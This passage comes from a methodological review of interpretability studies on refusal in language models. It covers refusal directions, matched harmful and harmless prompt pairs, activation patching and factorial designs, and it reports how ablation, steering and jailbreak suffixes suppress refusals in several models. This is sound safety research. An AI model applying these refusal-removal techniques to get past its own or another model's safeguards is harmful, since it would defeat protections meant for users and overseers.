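In *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues reused the recipe almost unchanged to study reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They drew 100 harmful prompts from the same four collections and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 JailbreakBench prompts.

The researchers used the direction to steer the model from refusal to compliance. This reversed 39 percent of refusals when they held the original chain of thought fixed, 70 percent when they removed it, and 94 percent when the model could write a new one under steering. When they gave the unsteered model a chain of thought that the steered model had written, it complied in 48 percent of cases. They conclude that both the activations and the written reasoning carry the refusal.

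Reusing prompts is an advantage here because Yang and colleagues drew on the same sources as the 2024 study, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the reasoning than from a change of prompts. They tightened the outcome filter so that the model refused every harmful prompt in the test set as well as in the extraction set. Compliance without steering is therefore zero, which makes the percentages easy to interpret, but they apply only to requests that this one model refuses.

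Their work also shows that the filter's results can depend heavily on the judge. They labelled 50 replies by hand and found that a search for stock phrases detected only 36 percent of the refusals, while a trained safety classifier detected 84 percent. The phrase search would therefore have counted many refused prompts as answered. The first-token score has a similar weakness for reasoning models, because their output begins with reasoning rather than with "I".

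Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues used more prompts in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (October 2026). They added the benchmarks JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT to the four harmful collections and drew 256 prompts for training, 463 for validation and 512 for testing. They again took the harmless prompts for extraction from Alpaca. In four models, they looked for the attention and MLP components that write the refusal direction into the residual stream. Intervening on 28 to 48 percent of the components before the chosen layer preserved 88 to 101 percent of the effect of steering the whole stream.

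The larger numbers of prompts reduce sampling error, but the contrast is still with Alpaca. Siu and colleagues report that attention components provide most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content. With these prompts, some of that signal could come from components that respond to requests for tutorials. Their final pruning step partly guards against this by selecting components for their effect on the model's replies. However, every intervention in that step still uses the direction extracted from the original contrast.

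Siu and colleagues describe their results as held-out, but they chose the layer for each model by its success rate on the full test set. The effect is probably small. With 512 prompts, the standard error of a success rate is about two percentage points at most, so picking the best of a few dozen layers can't inflate it much. The main results are also percentages of that best layer's success rate, so an inflated baseline would make them look lower. Still, choosing the layer on the validation set would have avoided the problem with no drawback.

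### Test prompts from the same family

A held-out test helps rule out a lucky result, but it is weak evidence of generality if the test prompts closely resemble the ones used for extraction. *JailbreakBench* (2024) takes nearly half of its 100 harmful behaviours from older benchmarks, with 18 from AdvBench and 27 from TDC2023 or HarmBench. The other 55 are original.

Arditi and colleagues removed prompts that appeared in both their extraction and test data, which eliminates exact copies but not paraphrases. For example, the post shows a reply to a request for a bomb-making tutorial, and AdvBench contains several requests for much the same thing. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that the creators of JailbreakBench checked it for duplicates of prompts in older collections, which makes JailbreakBench's 55 original behaviours the better test. Even these are mostly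 short English requests for plainly harmful things.

The same problem is worse for the harmless prompts, because the extraction and test sets both come from Alpaca. JailbreakBench has an alternative set of harmless prompts, which the 2024 study did not use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this set as 100 harmless behaviours, each matched by topic to a harmful one.

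Pooling related benchmarks, as Siu and colleagues did, also risks putting the same behaviour in both the training and the test set. JailbreakBench took some of its behaviours from AdvBench, so a pool of the two contains those behaviours twice unless the researchers remove the duplicates.

Two easy checks would make the tests more informative. The first is to report results separately for the 18, 27 and 55 behaviours from JailbreakBench's three sources. JailbreakBench does this for three jailbreak methods and reports fairly consistent success rates across the sources, though the rates are often lower on the original behaviours, which it attributes to a different mix of categories. Ablation may not follow the same pattern, but the breakdown requires no new prompts. The second check is to leave one whole benchmark out of the extraction set and test only on that benchmark.

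The classifiers of Wang and colleagues did badly on that second kind of test, but a refusal direction might do much better. A classifier fails when its threshold is wrong for a new collection, whereas ablation removes whatever lies along the direction and needs no threshold.

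## Matched pairs that differ only in harm

In the refusal-direction study, the harmless Alpaca prompts differed from the harmful prompts in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Researchers can reduce the differences in topic and phrasing by writing counterfactual pairs, in which they change a harmful prompt just enough to make it harmless, or a harmless prompt just enough to make it harmful.

### Pairs written by hand and by a model

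The best-known pairs come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test for over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in buying a can of coke. Others apply a violent verb to a safe target, such as killing weeds, or ask for a fictional character's private details. Every prompt is a single English question. The team varied the vocabulary and syntax within each type, so XSTest should be less repetitive than AdvBench.

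They then made the smallest edits that would turn these into clearly unsafe prompts, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. Six of the types have one unsafe prompt for each safe prompt, which gives 150 unsafe prompts. The other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, have one unsafe prompt for every two safe ones, which adds 50 for a total of 200.

Because some safe prompts in XSTest share an unsafe counterpart, discrimination and privacy make up 40 percent of the safe prompts but only 25 percent of the unsafe ones. Computing a direction by subtracting one group's mean from the other's therefore reintroduces a difference in topic. Averaging the 250 differences within pairs avoids this, because it counts each shared unsafe prompt twice.

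The edits also change the meaning more than the wording. Both prompts about killing contain "kill", which is useful if the researcher wants to hold an alarming word constant. But changing the target changes both the harm and the topic, which moves from computing to violence.

For a study of small models posted on the forum LessWrong, the author had a DeepSeek model write 1,000 pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible except for intent. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks how to cause an allergic reaction through someone's meal, and the harmless one asks how to cook safely for someone with allergies.

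The author reports that matched and generic prompts gave very similar directions on Qwen-1.8B-Chat, and that matching changed the results only slightly. This somewhat supports the original contrast with everyday instructions, though only for one small model.

The study also tested whether ablating one direction is enough to suppress refusal. It used seven models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and a separate set of 100 harmful prompts. Ablating the best single direction gave compliance scores of roughly 80 to 96 percent in four models, but only 39 percent in Phi-3-mini, 21 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 15 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating four directions together raised the score for Llama-3.2-1B to 36 percent. The author concludes that refusal is spread over several directions in some models.

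That may be right, but 36 percent is still low, and a single direction can also fail because the prompts gave a poor estimate of it. Repeating the comparison of matched and generic prompts on the Llama-3.2 models would help distinguish these explanations. The author reports that comparison only for Qwen-1.8B-Chat, where one direction worked well.

Automatic generation can also create new confounds. The harmless question about allergies contains the word "safely" and the harmful one contains "intentionally". If the generator often marks intent with such words, the mean difference will include their effect. Researchers can check for this by counting which words are much more common on one side of the pairs.

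### What matching cancels

Suppose an activation is a sum of separate contributions. Let c be whatever all the prompts share, h the effect of harm, t the effect of topic, f the effect of form (phrasing and length), and e noise, meaning everything else that varies. For harmful prompt x and harmless prompt y, the activations are

x = c + h + t + f + e

y = c + t′ + f′ + e′

Averaging each group and subtracting gives

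d = h + (mean t − mean t′) + (mean f − mean f′) + (mean e − mean e′).

Adding more unmatched prompts shrinks only the noise term, so the topic and form terms remain. If the prompts are perfectly matched, t = t′ and f = f′ in every pair, and the difference is h plus noise.

The matched difference is usually shorter than the unmatched one. Suppose the harm term has length 1, the topic and form terms each have length 2, and all three are at right angles to each other. The unmatched difference then has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the harm term accounts for a ninth of its squared length. The matched difference is just the harm term, with length 1. If the topic term pointed against the harm term, matching could make the vector longer, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated terms are more likely to be nearly at right angles.

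The algebra assumes that harm adds the same vector whatever the topic. If harm affects the activation differently in requests about weapons and requests about fraud, the matched difference averages those effects over the topics in the set. Matching still removes topic as a confound, but the result depends on which topics the researcher included.

### Pairing changes the variance and not the mean

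The choice of harmless prompts cancels the topic and form terms. Sorting the same prompts into pairs does not change the direction, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

The matched example from the introduction shows that changing the pairing can change how much the differences vary without changing their mean. The harmful prompts are at (3,1) and (3,3), and the harmless ones are at (1,1) and (1,3), where the second coordinate is topic. Pairing them by topic gives differences of (2,0) and (2,0). Swapping the partners gives (2,−2) and (2,2), which vary but still have a mean of (2,0). For the same reason, giving each AdvBench prompt a random Alpaca partner yields exactly the same mean direction as leaving the two groups unpaired.

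What pairing does change is the estimate of how uncertain the mean is. Take the activation's position along one direction, and suppose that it has variance s² in each group and that the two members of a pair have correlation ρ. With n pairs, an analysis that uses the pairs estimates the variance of the mean difference as

2s²(1 − ρ) / n,

while one that ignores them estimates it as 2s²/n. If ρ is 0.8, ignoring the pairs makes the estimated variance five times too large, and the standard error about 2.2 times too large. The researcher might then collect far more prompts than necessary or dismiss a real effect as noise.

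### Why patching needs aligned positions

Activation patching requires more closely matched prompts than a difference in means does, because it copies an activation from one prompt to the same token position in the other. If one prompt has an extra token near the beginning, the later words no longer line up, and patching changes more than whether the request is harmful. The two prompts should therefore have the same number of tokens, with the changed word in the same position, and ideally differ in only one token.

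*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the usual source for this advice, compared two ways of making the second prompt. One replaces the key words with similar words of the same token length, so that a prompt about the Eiffel Tower becomes one about the Colosseum. The other keeps the prompt and adds random noise to the vectors for its key tokens.

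Noise and replacement could lead to different conclusions. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair having the same number of tokens but different answers. The peak effect in GPT-2 XL's early-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Zhang and Nanda also used a task in which GPT-2 small must choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. Some attention heads copy that name to the output. On ordinary prompts, those heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one, which suggests that noise had disrupted the mechanism itself. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens whenever possible, with noise as an alternative when the tokens cannot be aligned.

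The result also depends on which token the researcher replaces. Replacing the two names in the opening clause revealed all three main copying heads under two of the three measures, while replacing the repeated name revealed at most one. A refusal study should try changing the verb in some pairs and its object in others. It should also count tokens with the studied model's tokenizer, since two prompts can be equally long for one model but not for another.

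Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts in a pair. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, for example, finds components that distinguish the two people but misses components that detect a political leader in both prompts.

This limitation applies to refusal. In Anthropic's bleach example, features for the human–assistant format affected whether the model refused. Both prompts in a matched pair have that format, so patching between them would miss its effect on refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component does and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

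One-token changes are easiest when a single token determines the right answer. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied how models close brackets in code, replaced a token for one opening bracket with a token for two, and kept only the altered prompts on which the model came to prefer the new answer. Such changes are harder to make when the pair must differ in harm, because a single token rarely determines whether a request is harmful.

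Results from many pairs are also hard to combine, because the changed word may be the third token in one pair and the tenth in another. Adding up the effects over all positions can mislead, since positive and negative effects cancel. On the task with two names, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that this cancellation changed 17 percent of the top 1 percent of connections, while using different samples of prompts changed only about 4 percent.

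They instead label spans of tokens by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject of a sentence. In a refusal study, the spans might be the opening, the action and the target of the request. With labelled spans, different pairs can have different lengths, but copying an activation between the two prompts in a pair still requires matching positions.

### When the lengths differ

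Researchers who can't equalise lengths can limit their readings to activations at the post-instruction tokens, which are identical for every request and line up when counted from the end. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reads only the last token, on 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts. This keeps the token's identity constant, but length and phrasing still affect its activations because attention carries information from the whole request to that token. Reading only the last token also can't show at which word the model began to treat the request as harmful.

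Another approach is to sort the prompts into length buckets, take the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts inside each bucket, and average those differences. Suppose 20 percent of the harmful prompts and 80 percent of the harmless ones are long, and being long raises the activation by 5 along some direction. Length alone then contributes (0.2 − 0.8) × 5 = −3 to the plain difference in means. Bucketing removes most of this contribution because prompts in the same bucket have similar lengths.

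Regression uses the exact lengths. The researcher fits

activation = a + b × harm + k × length + error,

where harm is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and b estimates the effect of harm at equal length. Suppose the harmful prompts score 5 higher along a direction and average 12 tokens, the harmless ones average 20 tokens, and each extra token lowers the score by 0.25. The difference in length accounts for −0.25 × (12 − 20) = 2, which leaves 3 for harm.

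Both methods need harmful and harmless prompts of similar lengths. If every harmful prompt has fewer than 10 tokens and every harmless one has more than 20, no bucket contains both kinds, and the regression has to extrapolate from short harmful prompts to long ones. Regression also assumes that each extra token has the same effect on activations, which a researcher can check by plotting activations against length.

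### A tight match with an uncertain label

The questions "How do I open my car without a key?" and "How do I open her car without a key?" differ in one short word at the same position, and many tokenizers would give them equal token counts. This makes them close to ideal for activation patching.

But it is unclear whether the second question is harmful. The person asking may be a thief, or may be helping a friend who has locked herself out. The first question may not be harmless either, since a thief could also write "my". If a latent responds equally to both, it may be insensitive to harm, or it may correctly reflect that neither is clearly harmful.

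Replacing "open" with "steal" in the second question makes the harm much clearer, but introduces an alarming word that the first question lacks. Adding the same context to both questions keeps the difference to one word, but context that makes one question clearly harmful tends to make the other less clearly harmless. For example, adding "and sell it before she notices" makes the question about her car plainly suspicious, but it also makes the question about my car suspicious.

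Word overlap gives a rough measure of the trade-off. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in either.

| Harmless prompt | Proposed harmful prompt | Word overlap | Is the harm clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open my car without a key | Open her car without a key | 8/10 = 0.80 | No |
| Open my car without a key | Steal her car without a key | 7/11 = 0.64 | Yes, but with an alarming word |
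| Cook for someone with allergies | Cause an allergic reaction | 8/21 = 0.38 | Yes |

The figures use the full questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of sensitive requests with refusals caused by missing knowledge. For each set, GPT-4o-mini edited one refused prompt of each kind into an answerable control. Each control had to have an overlap of at least 0.5 with the refused prompt, keep its opening and main keywords, and pass automated checks that a model would probably answer it and that the answer could be verified. This left 269 sets of four prompts. By the overlap threshold alone, the doubtful pair about the car would pass and the much clearer pair about allergies would fail.

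Checking labels against a model's replies doesn't fully solve this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the harmful part of a query, keeps its harmless context, and then confirms that GPT-4o answers the resulting query. This outcome filtering discards harmless requests that GPT-4o wrongly refuses. A better check is to have several people label each prompt without seeing any model's reply, and to report how often they agree.

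Keeping only the pairs on which everyone agrees will tend to leave pairs with larger and more obvious differences. The study should therefore report overlap and length before and after this filter.

### Pairs on either side of a policy

Sometimes a prompt's label depends on a policy rather than on harm in general. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same subjects. They tested it on 1,539 pairs of prompts, each pairing a request for manipulation with a factual question on the same subject.

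In one comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from matched pairs to the training data made the model much better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests about the same subject. Refusals of the harmless test prompts fell from 32.9 to 4.2 percent, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 percent.

These pairs are more alike in topic than in form, although the paper describes them as differing only in the requested intent. In one published example, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, while the harmful one is a command to argue that its enforcement of that policy was malicious. Each prompt has 17 words, but they share only 6 of their 26 distinct words. The other published example also pairs a harmless question with a harmful command. A model could do well on such pairs by answering questions and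 refusing commands.

Results on XSTest are some evidence against this shortcut. In another comparison, adding harmless prompts from the pairs cut refusals of the harmless test prompts from 53.0 to 4.6 percent, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts stayed at 13.2 percent. XSTest's safe prompts are all questions, so a general rule of answering questions should have reduced those refusals too. The model could still have learned such a rule for political questions alone, which harmless political commands would test.

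López-Ávila and colleagues also compared refusal rates by prompt length for models trained on two different sets. One set had controlled lengths, with a sixth of its prompts aimed at 2 to 4 words, a sixth at 4 to 8, a third at 8 to 15 and a third at more than 15. The other consisted of the harmful prompts from the pairs, with lengths left to the generator. The model trained on controlled lengths refused more harmful prompts in every length range. The gap was widest for prompts of 2 to 8 words and narrowed above 15, where the uncontrolled set had better coverage.

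Length may not explain the whole gap, because the two training sets also came from different generation procedures. But if a model's refusals vary with length, outcome filtering will favour some lengths over others and can undo the length matching. To keep lengths balanced, researchers should drop both members of a pair when either one fails the filter.

### What matching costs

Matching prompts closely can make some of them strange. One of XSTest's safe questions is why white grapes should not have kids. It resembles a discriminatory question about people, but it is also absurd, so comparing the two could capture the model's response to absurdity as well as to harm. If a single generator writes all the prompts and both members of each pair share its style, that style cancels in the difference, but the result may still not hold for requests that people write.

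Matching also narrows coverage. Pairs are easiest to write where a small edit turns a harmless request into a harmful one, so matched sets tend to contain requests near the boundary between the two. Some blatantly harmful requests have no natural harmless counterpart, and a model may process them differently. Matched sets also leave out most ordinary harmless requests, so they can't show whether a supposed harm latent is active on everyday text.

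A single harmless counterpart can hold only some properties of a harmful prompt fixed, so researchers can write several. *PatchBench* (2026) tests interventions that make a model refuse a jailbreak it previously answered. For each harmful prompt, it generates five harmless prompts that keep the structure of the request and five that reuse its harmful words in a harmless context. It also generates 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. A mechanistic study could use the same kind of set to find out which change in the prompt a latent responds to.

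The shorter vector is also harder to estimate, because the same amount of noise changes its direction more. A short vector can still be useful, since ablation uses only its direction and steering can multiply it by any strength.

In the earlier example, the matched difference had length 1 and the unmatched one had length 3. Suppose that each estimate also contains noise of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, then gives these results:

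| | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarity between two independent estimates** | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Similarity to the true harm direction** | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| **Similarity to harm with four times as many prompts** | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The unmatched direction looks far more reliable than the matched one when a researcher repeats the extraction, because topic and form are consistent across samples. But it is much further from the direction that represents harm, and adding prompts barely helps. The matched direction is noisy with few pairs and improves with more.

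Experimental results are less clear than this arithmetic suggests. In the LessWrong study, matched prompts gave a working direction on Qwen-1.8B-Chat. But in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) got much smaller difference vectors from topic-matched contrast sets, and intervening with these vectors had no effect. That paper is a single-author preprint on one small model.

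## Separating harm from alarming words and from refusal

Matched pairs hold topic and form constant while harm changes, but other properties can change with it. Harmful requests often contain alarming words, and models usually refuse these requests. A factorial design separates harm, alarming words and refusal by including prompts for every combination, even rare ones.

Two yes-or-no properties, such as harm and alarming words, give four groups of prompts, or cells. Let m₁₁ be the average measurement when both are present, m₁₀ when only harm is, m₀₁ when only alarming words are, and m₀₀ when neither is. Then

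effect of harm = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

effect of words = ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)]

interaction = (m₁₁ − m₁₀) − (m₀₁ − m₀₀).

The interaction measures whether alarming words matter more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. A study with only the first and last cells can compute only m₁₁ − m₀₀, which is the sum of the two effects. With all four cells, the researcher can estimate each effect separately if the prompts in different cells are otherwise alike.

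### Harm crossed with refusal

Zhao and colleagues grouped prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The harmful prompts that the model refused came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmful prompts it answered came from those two benchmarks and SORRY-Bench. The harmless prompts it refused all came from XSTest, and the harmless prompts it answered came from Alpaca and the rest of XSTest.

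The team read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last post-instruction token. At each position and layer, they averaged the refused harmful prompts to get one centre and the answered harmless prompts to get another. They then scored an activation h from a new prompt as

s = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, answered-harmless centre).

A positive score means the prompt lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. The other two groups test whether the score tracks harm or refusal, because each group would score positive in one case and negative in the other.

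In all three models, the answered harmful prompts mostly scored above zero at the last token of the request, and the refused harmless prompts mostly scored below zero, so the activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. At the last post-instruction token, the signs reversed, so the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

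The sources of the prompts could explain much of the first result. At that position, the team counted a harmful prompt as answered if the model answered it without the post-instruction tokens, so the answered set included AdvBench prompts that the model normally refuses. Some answered harmful prompts therefore came from the same source as the refused harmful ones, and the refused XSTest prompts came from the same source as some of the answered harmless ones, so grouping by source would produce the same pattern as grouping by harm.

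If the prompts' source explained the grouping at the second position, refused XSTest prompts would stay near the centre that includes other XSTest prompts, but they moved to the opposite one. The evidence that the second position reflects refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that the first reflects harm.

Another problem with the earlier position is that its token changes from prompt to prompt, and the collections differ in their final punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the last token of the request explained prompts' projections onto a harm direction of this kind in 71 of 75 runs. The study stopped using that direction as a comparison for the refusal direction. But after it subtracted the average for each final token, models trained on the same recipe still had similar projections, with a correlation of 0.74, so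 the final token is a serious confound but doesn't account for the whole signal.

### The low cosine and the reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of held-out prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction when the model refused and −0.14 when it answered.

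Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, adding the harm direction at its best layer produced a refusal rate of 94 percent, and adding the refusal direction produced 100 percent. The harm direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

The low cosine between the two directions is weak evidence that harm and refusal are separate, because both directions come mainly from the same two groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. The directions are taken at different token positions, and a model could represent a single property differently at each position, which would also give a low cosine.

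The reply-inversion test is better evidence. After each request, the team asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A more harmful request normally makes a refusal more likely, but here it should make the model say "Certainly", which is how a compliant reply might begin.

Steering harmless requests along the harm direction began to switch the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. A direction that represented only final punctuation would be unlikely to change the model's judgement this way.

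However, the team applied the two interventions to different tokens. They added the harm direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the post-instruction tokens, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the request. So at the same location, the harm direction changed the answer and the refusal direction did little. This still supports a difference between the two directions, but not the opposite effects that the team emphasises.

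The test has also had mixed results on newer models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered along a harm direction and changed 33 percent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The same paper's first test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 23 percent, but a repeat that included a random direction of equal length as a control changed none and pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence depends on the model, and perhaps on the strength of steering.

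Zhao and colleagues used the two readings to compare jailbreaks. Adversarial suffixes and templates generally lowered the refusal reading, and in some cases the harm reading stayed high. Some persuasive rewrites lowered the harm reading too, which suggests the model may have represented the request as harmless. The final token could also affect this comparison, because in the published examples the persuasive rewrite ends in a full stop, while the suffix ends in an unrelated word.

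The harm reading also depended on the prompts used to compute it. The team built a detector from this reading and tested it on moderation examples from OpenAI. With Qwen2, the detector recognised between 20 and 51 percent of the harmful examples, depending on the category. After the team added a small number of examples from the category under test, about 50 in one case, it recognised 83 to 95 percent. The original centre evidently represented the kinds of harm in its source benchmarks much better than harm in general.

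### Harm crossed with alarming words

In the July preprint *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether refusal depends on harm or on the words that often accompany it. The experiment ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on 120 prompts in each of four cells. Kwon fixed a list of trigger words in eight categories, such as violence, drugs and fraud, before looking at any results.

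The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, divided by whether they contained a trigger word. The harmless prompts with alarming language came from XSTest, and those without it came from Alpaca. The model refused these shares:

| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 100% | 100% |
| **Harmless** | 59% | 8% |

Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and secondarily on alarming words. The AdvBench comparison is the strongest part of the design because both cells share a source and a general style. It shows that the model can refuse harmful requests that contain no word from the list.

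Kwon describes this as "stripping" trigger words, but nobody removed words from the prompts. The two cells contain different AdvBench requests, so they can also differ in subject and severity. The cell without trigger words still contains alarming language. One of its examples asks about destroying the boss's car and another concerns insider trading, and a reader would find both suspicious even though neither contains a word from the list.

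This comparison can't show that harm causes the refusals either, because every prompt in it is harmful. To find the effect of harm, a researcher has to compare AdvBench with XSTest or Alpaca, which also differ from it in phrasing. The model might refuse requests because they are phrased like AdvBench prompts, whether or not they contain a trigger word. Kwon also trained a classifier to recognise harm from activations. It scored the two AdvBench cells almost identically, at 0.983 and 0.982, but their shared phrasing could explain that too.

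The harmless cells are more obviously confounded, because one contains only XSTest prompts and the other only Alpaca prompts. The 51-point difference between them therefore combines the effect of alarming words with every other difference between the collections. Kwon acknowledges this and treats the difference as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words.

The definition of alarming language also differs between the two rows. A harmful prompt counts as alarming if it contains a word from the list, while a harmless prompt counts if it comes from a collection designed to sound harmful. Only 54 of XSTest's safe prompts contained a listed word, too few for the planned cell, so Kwon decided before scoring the replies to include safe XSTest prompts with or without one, and kept the 54 as a separate check.

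### When every harmful prompt is refused

The interaction is (100 − 100) − (59 − 8) = −51 points. Because of a ceiling effect, this doesn't establish that alarming words matter only when a request is harmless. The model refused every harmful request with or without alarming words, so its refusal rate couldn't rise even if those words made it more inclined to refuse.

The problem is clearer in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a refusal rate p. The rates of 8 and 59 percent have log-odds of about −2.4 and 0.4, a difference of 2.8. If alarming words also added 2.8 for harmful prompts, and harmful prompts without them started at log-odds of 6, the refusal rate would rise from about 99.8 percent to almost exactly 100. A cell of 120 prompts would contain an average of 0.3 answered prompts without alarming words and 0.02 with them. Both cells would usually have a refusal rate of 100 percent,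 even though the words had the same effect on the log-odds as before.

The ceiling also prevents Kwon's regression from showing how much more strongly harm affects refusal than alarming words do. The regression gives a coefficient of 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words. But the model refused every harmful prompt, so a larger coefficient for harm always fits slightly better, and an ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate for it. The published value must depend on something that limits the coefficients, such as the penalty that many statistical packages apply by default. A penalty would also explain why the coefficient for words is 2.20 and not the 2.8 given by the harmless cells.

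Kwon recognised the ceiling and repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66 percent of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59 percent of those without, compared with 12 percent of the XSTest prompts. Kwon calls the seven-point difference real but small. If each cell again had 120 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about six points and the 95 percent interval roughly −5 to 19. The result is therefore compatible with trigger words having no effect, or an effect more than twice the estimate. It does rule out a very large effect on this model, which the result at the ceiling could not.

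### Does refusal have a representation of its own?

Kwon had earlier reached a similar conclusion to Zhao and colleagues. Using XSTest, Kwon found a cosine of about 0.1 in deep layers between a direction for harmful content and a direction for refusal, and took this as evidence that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The preprint withdraws that interpretation. When harmfulness and refusal don't match on XSTest, it is mostly because the model has refused a harmless prompt that contains alarming language, so the refusal direction partly represents that language.

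An example shows how this lowers the cosine. Let the first coordinate be harm and the second be alarming language, and suppose the model refuses whenever their sum is at least 2. It refuses all fifty harmful prompts, which lie at (1,1). Of fifty harmless prompts, it refuses 25 at (0,2) and answers 25 at (0,0). The mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts is (1,0), and the mean difference between refused and answered prompts is (0.67,1.33). The cosine between these differences is only 0.45, even though the model in this example has no third feature for refusal.

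With the crossed prompts, Kwon found that the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.34 with harm and 0.13 with alarming language. These figures are from middle layers and the earlier 0.1 was from deep layers, so the increase may partly reflect the change of layer. A cosine of 0.34 leaves most of the refusal direction unexplained by harm. The result is good reason to distrust the original cosine, but it doesn't show that refusal lacks a representation of its own.

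This objection does not directly apply to the main evidence from Zhao and colleagues. They kept the refused XSTest prompts for testing, so over-refusals were not used to compute their two directions. Their reply-inversion test also measures the directions' effects, which a low cosine similarity can't establish. But it does apply to part of their grouping result. At the last post-instruction token, refused XSTest prompts might lie near refused harmful ones because both contain alarming words. Comparing the refused XSTest prompts separately with those the model answered would help to rule this out.

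The two conclusions are also more compatible than they sound, because harm could be the main cause of refusal even if the model represents harm and refusal separately. That would fit the finding that steering along the harm direction can make a model refuse.

Later measurements mostly support some separation between harm and refusal. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure in five model families. But it took its prompt directions from the same two token positions that Zhao and colleagues used, so position remains a confound.

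Noise can also lower the cosine between two directions. Suppose repeated estimates of the first direction have an average cosine similarity of r₁ with each other, and repeated estimates of the second have an average of r₂. Dividing the observed cosine between the two directions by √(r₁r₂) approximately corrects for the noise. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.1 becomes 0.2. Researchers should report r₁ and r₂, especially when one group contains only a few over-refusals.

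### Prompts that could settle the disagreement

A better set would cross harm with alarming words by rewriting requests on the same subject, for example:

| | With an alarming word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | How do I hack my colleague's email? | How do I read my colleague's email without her knowing? |
| **Harmless** | How do I hack my email routine to save time? | How do I change my email routine to save time? |

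All four prompts are questions about email, written by the same author and ending in a question mark. A full set would need many such groups of four on different subjects, and people would need to label the harm before seeing any replies.

Researchers would then compare refused and answered prompts within each cell, which makes eight groups. They should extract the harm and refusal directions at the same token, and repeat the comparison at several tokens. If refusal has its own representation, refused and answered prompts should differ in a similar way in all four cells, along a direction with low cosine similarity to the harm direction. If alarming language caused the low similarity, the refusal direction should align much more closely with the harm direction when researchers use only the two cells without alarming words.

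Researchers can choose whether a prompt is harmful and how it is worded, but not whether the model refuses it. At a refusal rate of 8 percent, they would need about 625 plain harmless prompts to obtain 50 refusals. Qwen2.5-1.5B would supply no answered harmful prompts if it continued to refuse every one. SmolLM2 is more suitable because it answered 41 percent of the harmful prompts that had no trigger words.

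Sampling several replies to each prompt would give a refusal rate, which is more informative than a single yes or no. It would not give different prompt activations for refused and answered replies, because the model computes those activations before it generates any reply. Prompts with higher refusal rates might still involve more severe harm, so the human labels should include severity.

The last step is to repeat the reply-inversion test with both directions applied at the same tokens and strength, alongside random directions of equal length. If the harm direction still changes the model's judgement of harm while the refusal direction changes only whether it answers, the difference would not be due to where the researchers intervened.

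### Harm or broader moral content

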